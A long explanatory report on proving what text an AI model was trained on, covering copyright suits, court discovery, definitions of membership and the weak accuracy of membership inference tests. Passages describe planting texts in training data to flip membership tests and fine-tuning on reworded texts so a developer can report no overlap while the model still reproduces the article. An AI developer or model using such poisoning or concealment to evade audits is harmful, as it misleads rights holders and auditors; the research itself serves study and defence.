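# Who should bear the burden of proving what an AI model was trained on

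## The dispute and the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. The organisation that builds it, called the developer, trains it on a vast body of existing text, including web pages, books, news articles, computer code and sometimes the conversations of the developer's own users. Most developers publish little about what text they used. Law and policy have not settled who should have to supply the evidence when an author says that a developer used a particular book and the developer denies it or declines to comment.

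The biggest disputes are over copyright. Sidney Stein, a judge in Manhattan, is overseeing about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, including complaints that the Authors Guild and The New York Times filed in late 2023. The parties have asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted material is "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. On November 6, 2026, Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The publishers are asserting claims over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Fair use matters only for works that a developer copied, so there is also a simpler factual question of whether the developer used each work.

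### How training data becomes a model

The clearest view of the process comes from the few developers that publish nearly everything about it. One is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory built a family of models, from collecting web pages to making the final adjustments.

They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added computer code, mathematics pages, Wikipedia and academic PDFs. The institute collected the PDFs with its own crawler, a program that visits websites and copies what it finds. The crawler identified itself, obeyed robots.txt (a file listing what a site's owner wants crawlers to leave alone) and did not bypass paywalls. Commercial developers may also license archives from publishers or reuse what customers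 type into their products.

Most of the pages a crawler gathers never reach the model. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language cut the Olmo 3 web pool to 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web pages, or about one crawled document in eighty. Many of the discarded pages were duplicates, so their text may have survived in another copy. The developers also weighted the remaining documents by quality. In one example they give, they dropped the bottom 40 percent of documents and repeated the top 5 percent seven times. A publisher whose server logs record a crawler's visit therefore knows that someone collected its pages, but not much about whether or how often they were used in training.

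Training runs in phases. Pretraining takes over 90 percent of the computing, and for Olmo 3 it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Mid-training comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with a smaller and more specialised body of data. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, meaning software wrote or reworked the text. Two of the synthetic collections are named "Reddit To Flashcards" and "Wiki To RCQA". A model can therefore be trained on a person's writing in a form its author would not recognise.

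Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Developers train the model on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They then give it problems and reward successful attempts.

Each step leaves records, and most of them stay with the developer.

| Step | Typical records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Crawler logs, copies of pages | Developer; site owners have their own server logs; Common Crawl is public |
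| Licensed and user data | Contracts, delivery files, account logs | Developer; the licensor has a copy of the contract |
| Filtering and deduplication | Filter code, blocklists, quality scores | Developer |
| Pretraining and mid-training | Final data mix, sampling order, training logs, saved copies of the model | Developer |
| Synthetic data | Source texts, prompts, name of the generating model | Developer, or an outside supplier |
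| Post-training | Sample answers, ratings, the model's own attempts | Developer and its contractors |

Even good records of training data have limits. Ettinger and colleagues note that the data mixes they released are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. The token count is complete, but the document list includes every document that contributed at least one token, so an article can be listed even if the model was trained on only a small part of it.

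### Weights, probabilities and access

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. The list contains no index of the documents the model was trained on, so nobody can open the file and look up an author's name.

The weights do determine probabilities. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Suppose a sentence has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.01. For a full article the product would be absurdly small, so researchers add up logarithms instead and call the sum the log-likelihood:

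log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + … + log p(token T, given all the tokens before it)

Loss is the log-likelihood with the sign reversed, averaged over the T tokens. Low loss means the text was easy for the model to predict. The four-token sentence has a log-likelihood of about −4.6 (using natural logarithms) and a loss of about 1.15. If training on that sentence raised each token's probability to 0.9, its loss would fall to about 0.11.

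Much of the work on detecting training data from outside uses a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. An article with a surprisingly low loss may have been in the training data. The loss may also be low because the article is full of stock phrases or because other sites quoted it at length.

How much of this an outsider can measure depends on their access to the model. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model and compute its loss on any text. If access is through an interface, often called an API, the model runs on the developer's machines, and users send in text and get text back. Some interfaces also return probabilities for a few likely tokens, but many don't, which leaves researchers to work from the model's answers. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) looks for memorised text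 this way, using only API access.

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosing how pretraining was done. The 27 releases with open weights but limited access to data and code met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met more than 10. Twenty-three of them disclosed the size of the training data, but only one met the criterion for naming public datasets. The 14 releases with substantially open data and code met 16.07 criteria on average. Islam and Zaman say the gap is partly due to their method, because openness about data was used both to group the releases and to score some of the criteria.

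Disclosure can also shrink from one release to the next. Meta's first Llama model came with a list of named sources and the share of each, but the reports on later versions have no equivalent. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that scores fell in 11 and rose in six.

Transparency is also low at the company level. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major developers, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. New criteria and newly included companies may account for some of the drop, but training data was among the topics companies were most opaque about.

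Full disclosure is possible, at least for developers who choose their data with disclosure in mind. The makers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, offer every training dataset for download with its version and licence, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release that includes data mixtures and saved copies of the model from every major training stage.

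### Who wants proof, and for what

A small publisher with 500 articles on its website might notice that a new AI model answers questions about their subjects in phrases that seem familiar, and suspect that the developer trained it on the whole archive. The publisher would have the articles, their publication dates, its server logs and whatever access to the model the developer sells, but it could not see the pages the developer collected, the filters it applied or the final mix of training data. If the publisher could prove that its archive was used, it could ask for a licence fee, sue for damages or demand that the developer stop using the archive.

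Other people have different reasons for wanting to know what a model was trained on. Someone whose medical history or home address was on a scraped page might ask for that information to be deleted or complain to a data protection authority. Islam and Zaman cite earlier research that recovered training text from a model's outputs, and some of that text contained personal information. Regulators want to know whether developers are obeying the law, including the EU's requirement to publish a summary of training content. Business customers want to know whether using a model could create legal problems for them. They also want to know whether it trained on the questions in a test, because it could then score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

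Safety auditors, who judge from outside the development team whether a model is dangerous, share that concern about tests and may also need to know whether its training data included hazardous material. None of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for reporting overlap between training and evaluation data, although some reported it for selected benchmarks.

These people need different kinds of answers. The publisher wants to show that its articles were in the data. An auditor will often want assurance that something was *not* there, which is harder to get from outside because a model can fail to repeat a text it was trained on.

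### Burdens, standards and presumptions

The legal phrase "burden of proof" has two meanings, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a case about a disabled child's schooling.

The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence on a point. If the publisher has this burden and offers only a suspicion, its claim fails before the developer has to answer.

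The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the point undecided. When a judge thinks the 500 articles are exactly as likely to have been in the data as not, the publisher loses if it carries this burden and wins if the developer carries it.

The history of *Schaffer* shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a close case. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. After a federal court said the burden belonged to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents as the party seeking relief, which is the usual rule in American civil cases, and remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced. Such cases may be less rare in disputes over training data, where a claimant can have little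 more than statistical hints while the developer can have complete records.

The parents also argued that fairness forbids making people prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge" of their opponent, an argument that bears directly on AI developers. O'Connor called this their most plausible argument but rejected it, in part because the law already gave parents a right to see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. The 500-article publisher has no comparable right before it sues.

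The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Most American civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. A publisher that persuades a judge there is a 60 percent chance its work was used in training meets that standard, but would probably fail the stricter "clear and convincing" standard. Employers must prove that workers are exempt from overtime pay, and in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), workers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hold employers to the stricter standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The justices unanimously declined. By that reasoning, one side's control of the evidence is not enough to change the standard of proof in an American court.

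Under a rebuttable presumption, once a claimant shows certain facts, a court treats another fact as true unless the other side disproves it. For example, a law could require courts to presume that the developer had used the 500 articles if the publisher showed that the developer's crawler had copied them. Several proposals would create such presumptions for training data.

The strength of such a rule depends on what the developer must do to rebut the presumption. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the burden of production, and the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally. Under Idaho's counterpart, *Rule 301* of the Idaho Rules of Evidence, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved if the opponent produces no evidence against it. To avoid that, the opponent needs only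 enough evidence for reasonable people to conclude that the fact is untrue. A developer with a credible record of its filtering might do this easily. A legislature that wanted a stronger rule could shift the burden of persuasion as well by statute.

### Disclosure, detection and the court order

The work of showing what a model was trained on usually falls on either the developer or outsiders. A disclosure rule requires the developer to describe its data or certify it, which means backing a statement about the data with a third party's check, a cryptographic proof or secure hardware. Where no such rule applies, outsiders have to detect from the model's behaviour whether particular data was used. The developer has the records, but readers of a disclosure have to trust those records or find a way to check them. Detection needs no cooperation from the developer beyond access to the model, but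 its results come with error rates.

Courts offer a route between the two. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other through a process called discovery, and a judge can enforce the demand. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios have sued Midjourney, which makes image and video generators. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a protocol the parties had agreed on for handing over Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), an entry in a news tracker on AI copyright cases, gives the terms. Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It must then copy all of that data, including captions and metadata, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must declare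 under penalty of perjury that nothing was left out, and the studios can question that person under oath.

That is far more than any public summary would contain, and whoever provides it faces a personal penalty for lying. Music publishers suing Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, won something narrower in September 2025. A magistrate judge ordered the company to give them the text and metadata of two collections of books, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026).

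But discovery is slow, and the parties can fight over every question. Midjourney chose in November 2025 to answer by producing its records, but the judge didn't approve the protocol until ten months later. In the meantime, the two sides argued over whether a request to describe a process in detail also covered the company's data filters, according to the court filing *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025). Discovery also requires a lawsuit, and a complaint strong enough to survive the first attempts to dismiss it. The Midjourney data went to the studios' lawyers and experts, not to the public, and the two sides are splitting the cost of transfer and storage. Disney can afford its half, but a publisher with 500 articles might spend more to find out whether a developer used them than it could recover.

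## What it means for a model to have been trained on a work

Even with the developer's complete records, a publisher with 500 articles would have to decide what to look for. Its experts could search for exact copies of the articles, passages that other sites quoted, or rewritten versions. Each search might give a different answer, so whether a developer trained on a work depends partly on what "trained on" means.

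Under the narrowest definition, a text is a member of a model's training data if the developer updated the model's weights on that exact string of tokens, whether in pretraining, mid-training or post-training. Collecting or storing a text without training on it does not count.

Training software cuts long documents into pieces, and filters may drop some of the pieces, so the training data may contain only part of a novel. In that case, whether the text was included has a yes-or-no answer for each passage but not for the novel as a whole.

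### Exact, neighbourhood and influence-based definitions

Under the exact definition, changing one comma produces a different text, so many researchers also count close variants. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a neighbourhood. Given a measure d of the distance between two texts and a radius r, the text x is a member if the training data contains at least one text x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r. A radius of zero gives the exact definition.

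Whether two texts count as neighbours depends heavily on the measure used. A common measure is n-gram overlap, which counts two texts as neighbours if they share an n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. Mangaokar and colleagues give the example of "Harry Potter drew his wand" and "The wand was drawn by Harry Potter". If each word is a token, these sentences are neighbours at n = 2 because both contain "Harry Potter", but they are also neighbours of every other sentence that contains that name. At n = 3 they are not neighbours, because they share no run of three words. Other measures count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, or use software to score how similar the texts are in meaning.

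Under an influence-based definition, a model was trained on a work if the work changed the model. In principle, one could test this by training the model twice, with the work and without it, and comparing the results. But influence comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off, and retraining a commercial model to settle one claim would cost far too much. Cheaper estimates exist, but one that *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) describes still requires training about 20 models.

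| What happened | Exact | Neighbourhood | Influence-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sites quoted the work, and the developer trained on those pages | Only the quoted passages are members | Yes, if a quotation is long enough | Depends on how much they quoted, and how often |
| The developer trained on a near-copy | Only passages that match word for word | Yes | Usually |
| The developer trained on a translation | No | Only if the measure compares meaning across languages | Possibly |
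| The developer downloaded the work but filtered it out | No | No, unless a variant got through | No, unless a variant got through |
| The developer used the work only to train a filter | No | No | Possibly |
| The developer used the work only to evaluate the model | No | No | Only if the scores guided later choices |
| The developer trained on the output of another model, which had trained on the work | Only passages the output repeats | Only if the output is close to the work | Possibly |
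| The model fetched the work to answer a user's question | No | No | No |

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measures how much influence near-copies have on a model compared with exact copies. The researchers planted 100-token passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four small models, then worked out how many exact copies would have left an equally strong trace. An altered copy with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact one, and a copy with half the tokens replaced had 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases scored between 0.13 and 0.34, and those that kept more of the original wording scored higher. They caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

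A work that a developer downloaded and then filtered out is not a member under any of the definitions, but the download may still be unlawful. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case in California, the judge considered the company's library of pirated books separately from training. He declined to rule that fair use covered the library copies, and a proposed $1.5 billion settlement followed.

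It is less clear whether a model was trained on a work that was used only to choose its training data. Wahdany and colleagues studied pipelines in which a private set of images guides the choice of public images, and the model trains only on the public ones. They planted a few samples in the public pool and looked for signs of which private images had guided the selection. In the worst case, with 100 satellite images as the private set, they identified 21.4 percent of the images used while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. They confirmed that planted samples leave a detectable trace in a model, but in the individual trials they counted which samples the pipeline selected, without training a new model each time. So a developer can truthfully say that it never trained on a set of records even though its model reveals that some of them guided the selection.

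Retrieval is easy to mistake for training. When a chatbot searches the web, software adds the pages it finds to the text that the model reads before answering. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the model can't access the page in the next conversation unless the software fetches it again. An accurate quotation from a chatbot with search turned on is therefore no evidence that the developer trained on the article. To test for training, a publisher would have to turn search off. Retrieval may raise its own copyright questions, and a fetched article could later become part of the training data if the developer trains on saved conversations.

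### Completing text that was removed

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model's ability to continue an article word for word shows that the article was in its training data. They removed text from the training data and retrained the model.

Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. For each model, they then deleted from the training data every exact occurrence of the 50-token sequences it had completed, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

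A stricter filter deleted any passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed about 31 percent of the training data, but models trained on the rest still completed about 1 percent of the sequences.

The explanation lies in near-copies and predictable patterns. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one. Many were boilerplate, such as genealogy pages that repeat the same sentences with a different surname. After the strictest filter, most of the remaining sequences were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model inventing distinctive text that happened to match a deleted passage. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a different model of 1.5 billion parameters,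 which completed 74.4 percent of the sequences without having seen them verbatim.

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a work, that is good evidence that the wording was somewhere in the training data. It is weaker evidence that the developer took the passage from the claimant's own site, since the developer could have used a near-copy from elsewhere.

A developer could also exploit the gap deliberately. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them briefly further) on altered versions of recent texts, including part of a New York Times article. The altered versions shared no n-gram with the originals, yet many of the models could then reproduce the originals exactly or almost exactly. A developer could therefore accurately report no n-gram overlap even though its model can reproduce the article.

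### Training on another model's output

A work can influence a model indirectly through synthetic data. Suppose one company trains model A on a novel. A second company has model A write millions of passages, removes any that resemble known books, and trains model B on the rest. Model B then writes the training data for model C. Training one model to imitate another through its output is called distillation, and it can pass on behavioural traits as well as knowledge. Model C's training data does not contain the novel itself and may contain nothing that closely resembles it, but the novel may still have influenced model C.

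Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering". An American copyright claimant without direct proof of copying normally shows that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar. With model C, the claimant may have no similar passage to show a court, and another company may hold the evidence of access. This can happen without bad intent. Olmo 3's developers document their sources unusually well, yet they too relied heavily on synthetic data in mid-training.

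Their remedy borrows from American criminal procedure, where courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search, the "fruit of the poisonous tree". It works in stages:

1. A court rules that training model A infringed copyright and that fair use does not excuse it.
2. The claimant makes an initial showing that a later model is "principally derived" from model A. Examples include starting from A's weights, distilling from A, or relying on A's output for a material share of the training data.
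3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted.
4. The later developer can rebut the presumption with auditable records of an independent, lawful source for its data. Alternatively, it can prove that it removed the taint by retraining on clean data or by "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase the influence of particular data from a trained model.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that the developer should carry the burdens of both production and persuasion, because it alone holds the records. If the developer fails to meet these burdens, remedies would range from royalties and limited injunctions to destruction of the model in exceptional cases.

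Mukherjee and Chang answer the objection that their proposal would chill innovation by pointing out that it takes effect only after a court has ruled against the first model. That also limits how much the proposal can help. An author would need a ruling against model A and then evidence of how model C descends from it, which is the kind of evidence outsiders lack. Mukherjee and Chang expect transparency rules and court-ordered disclosure to supply some of it.

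A more basic objection is that the presumption could penalise a model that contains nothing recognisable from the author's book. Copyright law currently has no such rule, and Mukherjee and Chang cite the legal scholar Mark Lemley's warning that a strict version could penalise valuable products that don't infringe. A cure could also be hard to prove, because Liu and colleagues' retrained models, which closely match the proposed clean rebuild, still completed some of the deleted text.

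### What copyright, privacy and safety questions need

Copyright protects expression, so a copyright claim needs a neighbourhood definition, one that counts training on text close to the work, with closeness judged mainly by wording. Exact membership would miss an edited copy of an article, while a definition based on influence alone would include facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Even short passages can matter, since the EU's highest court held in 2009 that copying an 11-word extract could infringe if the words expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Wording isn't the only test because an author's rights also cover adaptations such as translations. The claimant may also have a separate claim over the download, even if no training followed.

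For privacy, content matters more than wording. If a model reveals someone's diagnosis, it makes little difference whether it quotes or rephrases the medical record. A privacy claim therefore needs a neighbourhood based on meaning. Sometimes it also needs a definition based on influence, because the curation experiments exposed records that no model had trained on.

Safety auditors usually want to know what a model has learned to do, so they need a definition of "trained on" based on content or influence. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data for reworded test questions. They found at least one match for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python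 exercises. Some of the exercises are so ordinary that matches are to be expected, but no standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the matching pairs.

When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded questions from a reasoning test, at a rate of four per 10,000 training items, scores on the test's other questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases leave only a weak trace, but they measured memory for exact wording, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues measured performance. A record search that finds no matching text may satisfy a judge in a copyright case, but an auditor may still not know whether reworded test questions raised the model's scores.

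### Planted texts and wrong answers

Mangaokar and colleagues found that outside tests remain unreliable even when close variants count as members. A test that reacts to a near-copy would then be right, but someone can still plant texts in the training data that make a test give the wrong answer. The planted texts change how the test scores the disputed document without changing whether it is a member.

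The researchers fine-tuned models on 100,000 background documents and 500 documents of interest, and held out another 500 for comparison. Membership tests are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5. When neighbours were defined by a shared run of seven tokens, five tests scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on one set of documents. After the planting, they scored between 0.09 and 0.41, so they ranked non-members above members more often than not.

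Pooling many documents did not help. Dataset inference produces a p-value, and a low one suggests that the developer used the collection. The p-value went from 0.007 to 0.999 for a collection that was in the training data, and from 0.952 to below 0.001 for one that was not.

Better tests may be more exposed. Mangaokar and colleagues prove an inequality about the gap between a test's average score for members and its average score for non-members:

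gap without planting + gap with planting ≤ δ

δ measures how far the planted texts fall short of the effect the attacker wants, so it is zero if they work perfectly. In that case, a test with a gap of 0.3 on clean data would have a gap of −0.3 or lower after planting. In the experiment above, the test that did best on clean data did worst after the texts were planted.

The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and it took ten planted texts to make each non-member document look like a member. Planting texts in pretraining data would be harder because they would first have to get through the developer's filters, although Mangaokar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers poisoned such data.

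Given this finding, an accuser cannot rely on a positive test alone to prove a case. The developer can reply that someone planted the signal, and Mangaokar and colleagues give the example of a disgruntled author who does so to support a baseless lawsuit. An honest developer also cannot rely on a negative test to clear its name, or on a positive one to prove that it included certain data, such as records of a minority group in a fairness audit. For both sides, the training records are better evidence than the test, because someone with access to them can search for the document and its neighbours directly.

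## Testing whether one document was in the training data

A publisher that can't see a developer's records has to test the model itself. For a single document, the usual method is membership inference. The publisher runs the document through the model, scores how well the model predicts the text, and classifies the document as training data if the score passes a threshold. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them, so much of the research on these tests tries to distinguish such texts from those in the training data.

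### Scores and thresholds

Write ℓ for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, and T for the number of tokens in the document. Most tests use some version of the following scores, where a higher score suggests membership:

Loss score = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) / T

Min-K% score = the average of the lowest K percent of the ℓ values

Reference ratio = loss score under the suspected model − loss score under a reference model

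The loss score is the loss with its sign reversed. For the earlier four-token sentence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is −1.15. Its weakness is that a page of legal boilerplate will score high whether or not the developer trained on it.

Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens in a text. A text that was not in the training data is likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text should raise those probabilities. With K set at 50, the sentence's score is the average for its two least likely tokens, or −1.84.

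The reference ratio deals with easy texts more directly, by comparing the suspected model with a similar one that did not train on the document. If that reference model gave the four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.05, its loss score would be −1.38 and the ratio would be 0.23. (Subtracting logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio, hence the name.) Both models would give boilerplate high probabilities, so its ratio would be close to zero. The comparison works best when the two models' training differs only in whether it included the document, but a publisher seldom has such a reference model.

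To set the threshold, the tester scores documents that the developer did not use for training. If ten out of 1,000 pass, the false-positive rate is about 1 percent.

### Why AUC is not enough for an accusation

Researchers usually report a test's area under the curve (AUC), on which random guessing scores 0.5. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, so AUC reflects every possible threshold, including some that would wrongly flag half of all documents that were not in the training data.

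Someone making an accusation needs a single, strict threshold. If a publisher tests 500 articles and the developer used none of them, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still flag about 25 articles, and one with a 1 percent rate would flag about five. The useful measure is the share of training documents that the test catches at such a strict threshold. AUC is a poor guide to that share, because a test can rank most training documents slightly above most other documents even when the documents with the highest scores are a mix of the two.

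### Early successes and fairer comparisons

Early results looked promising, with reported AUCs of about 0.8 on benchmarks such as WikiMIA. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia passages from before 2017, and its non-members date from 2023 or later. A model released between those dates could have trained on the older passages but not on the newer ones.

This kind of test can mislead because old and new passages differ in ways besides whether the model was trained on them. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to tell the two groups apart without using a language model. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, they identified 52.3 percent of WikiMIA's members by looking only at the dates mentioned in each passage, and 94.7 percent with a simple classifier that looked at word choice. The best published membership test had identified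 43.2 percent.

"Blind" methods like these beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. Even a one-month gap in dates left clues, since scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term for a conference with a deadline that month. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that a test detects whether a document was in the training data.

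Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, made a fairer comparison. They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and took non-members from part of the same collection that its makers had set aside. They tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. No test had an AUC above 0.6 except on computer code. On the largest model, across the whole collection, the loss score had an AUC of 0.513 and the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.558.

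Duan and colleagues attribute this partly to the way developers train large models. They use an enormous amount of text, most of it about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Documents that were not used for training also share wording with the training data. In the average Wikipedia article of this kind, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a stronger test would do better. The test, which few accusers could afford, involves training many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checking which group the suspected model resembles. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in each test.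 Under ordinary training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Of the 1,000 texts the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Changing the random seed, which fixes the order of the training data, could also reverse the verdict on an individual document.

Researchers now have better ways to make fair comparisons. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares text that an open model trained on before a fixed point in training with text it trained on afterward, since both come from the same source. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matches documents inside and outside the training data on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. It applies 18 tests to OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute. Two tests reached the best AUC, 0.68. One of them is among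 the oldest and simplest, and adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly at all from there to 32 billion.

Curated maths problems were the exception. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that developers often use to test models, the compression test had an AUC of 0.99 for the largest model. Membership inference may therefore be more useful for detecting training on test questions than on news articles.

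When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, one mismatch raised the loss test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the compression test's by 0.31. So a tester who suspects a mismatch can't correct for it by assuming it inflated the results.

Most of these tests also need token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only text. It gives a model the opening of a passage, asks it many times to write the rest, and measures how much of the real continuation appears. On WikiMIA, the test reached an AUC of 0.64 against a version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test. Hallinan and colleagues knew about WikiMIA's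 date problem, but few alternatives exist for models whose training data is secret. They also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, though it still separates members from non-members by date.

### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on how much one document changes a model. The experiment used the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion parameters. The Allen Institute had pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens and then mid-trained it on 50 billion more. Because the institute publishes the data and the random seed, Banaei and colleagues could repeat the whole mid-training stage with the same text in the same order, except for about 0.2 percent of the chunks of text, which they replaced with documents of their own. For comparison, they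 used the institute's released model, which had trained on the original chunks.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs and were mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, were similar in length and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data, so any link between a document's style or date and whether it was included could arise only by chance.

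The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and was new to the model, which the researchers checked by searching the earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. Seeing a document once made each of its tokens about 2 percent more probable on average, after subtracting the change in the document's partner. In 85.4 percent of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner.

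Training on a document leaves a trace, but it is seldom strong enough to identify the document. Gains varied between documents by more than the average effect. With the twin as the reference model, the test had an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8 percent of training documents at a 1 percent false-positive rate and 0.19 percent at a 0.1 percent rate.

An outsider would not have the twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried weaker references. The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

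| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Same, with a threshold for each domain | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss score) | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Public copy of the model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 87 |
| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.2% | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 16.5% | 13 |

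Min-K% without a reference model did little better than the loss score, with an AUC of 0.527. A refined version of the reference ratio divides each document's score by an estimate of its random noise. With the twin as reference, this raised the share of members caught from 3.8 to 8.8 percent. The AUC rose only from 0.767 to 0.778, so it reflects little of the improvement.

Setting a separate threshold for each domain also helped, because the inserted arXiv papers had made the model better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Papers it had never trained on gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, while training on a particular paper added only 0.023 more. A single threshold had to be high enough to exclude these untrained papers, which made it too high for other kinds of document. This should concern anyone using these tests, since a document can score high because the model trained on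 similar ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each domain raised the share of members caught to 16.5 percent, or 31.4 percent with the refined score. The first figure averages very different results. The test caught 52.0 percent of Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 percent of full arXiv papers. It caught 8.5 and 12.7 percent of two groups of Wikipedia pages. A tester needs non-members from the same domain to set each threshold. The rates are uncertain because each threshold depended on a few high-scoring non-members. The experiment did not include news articles or novels.

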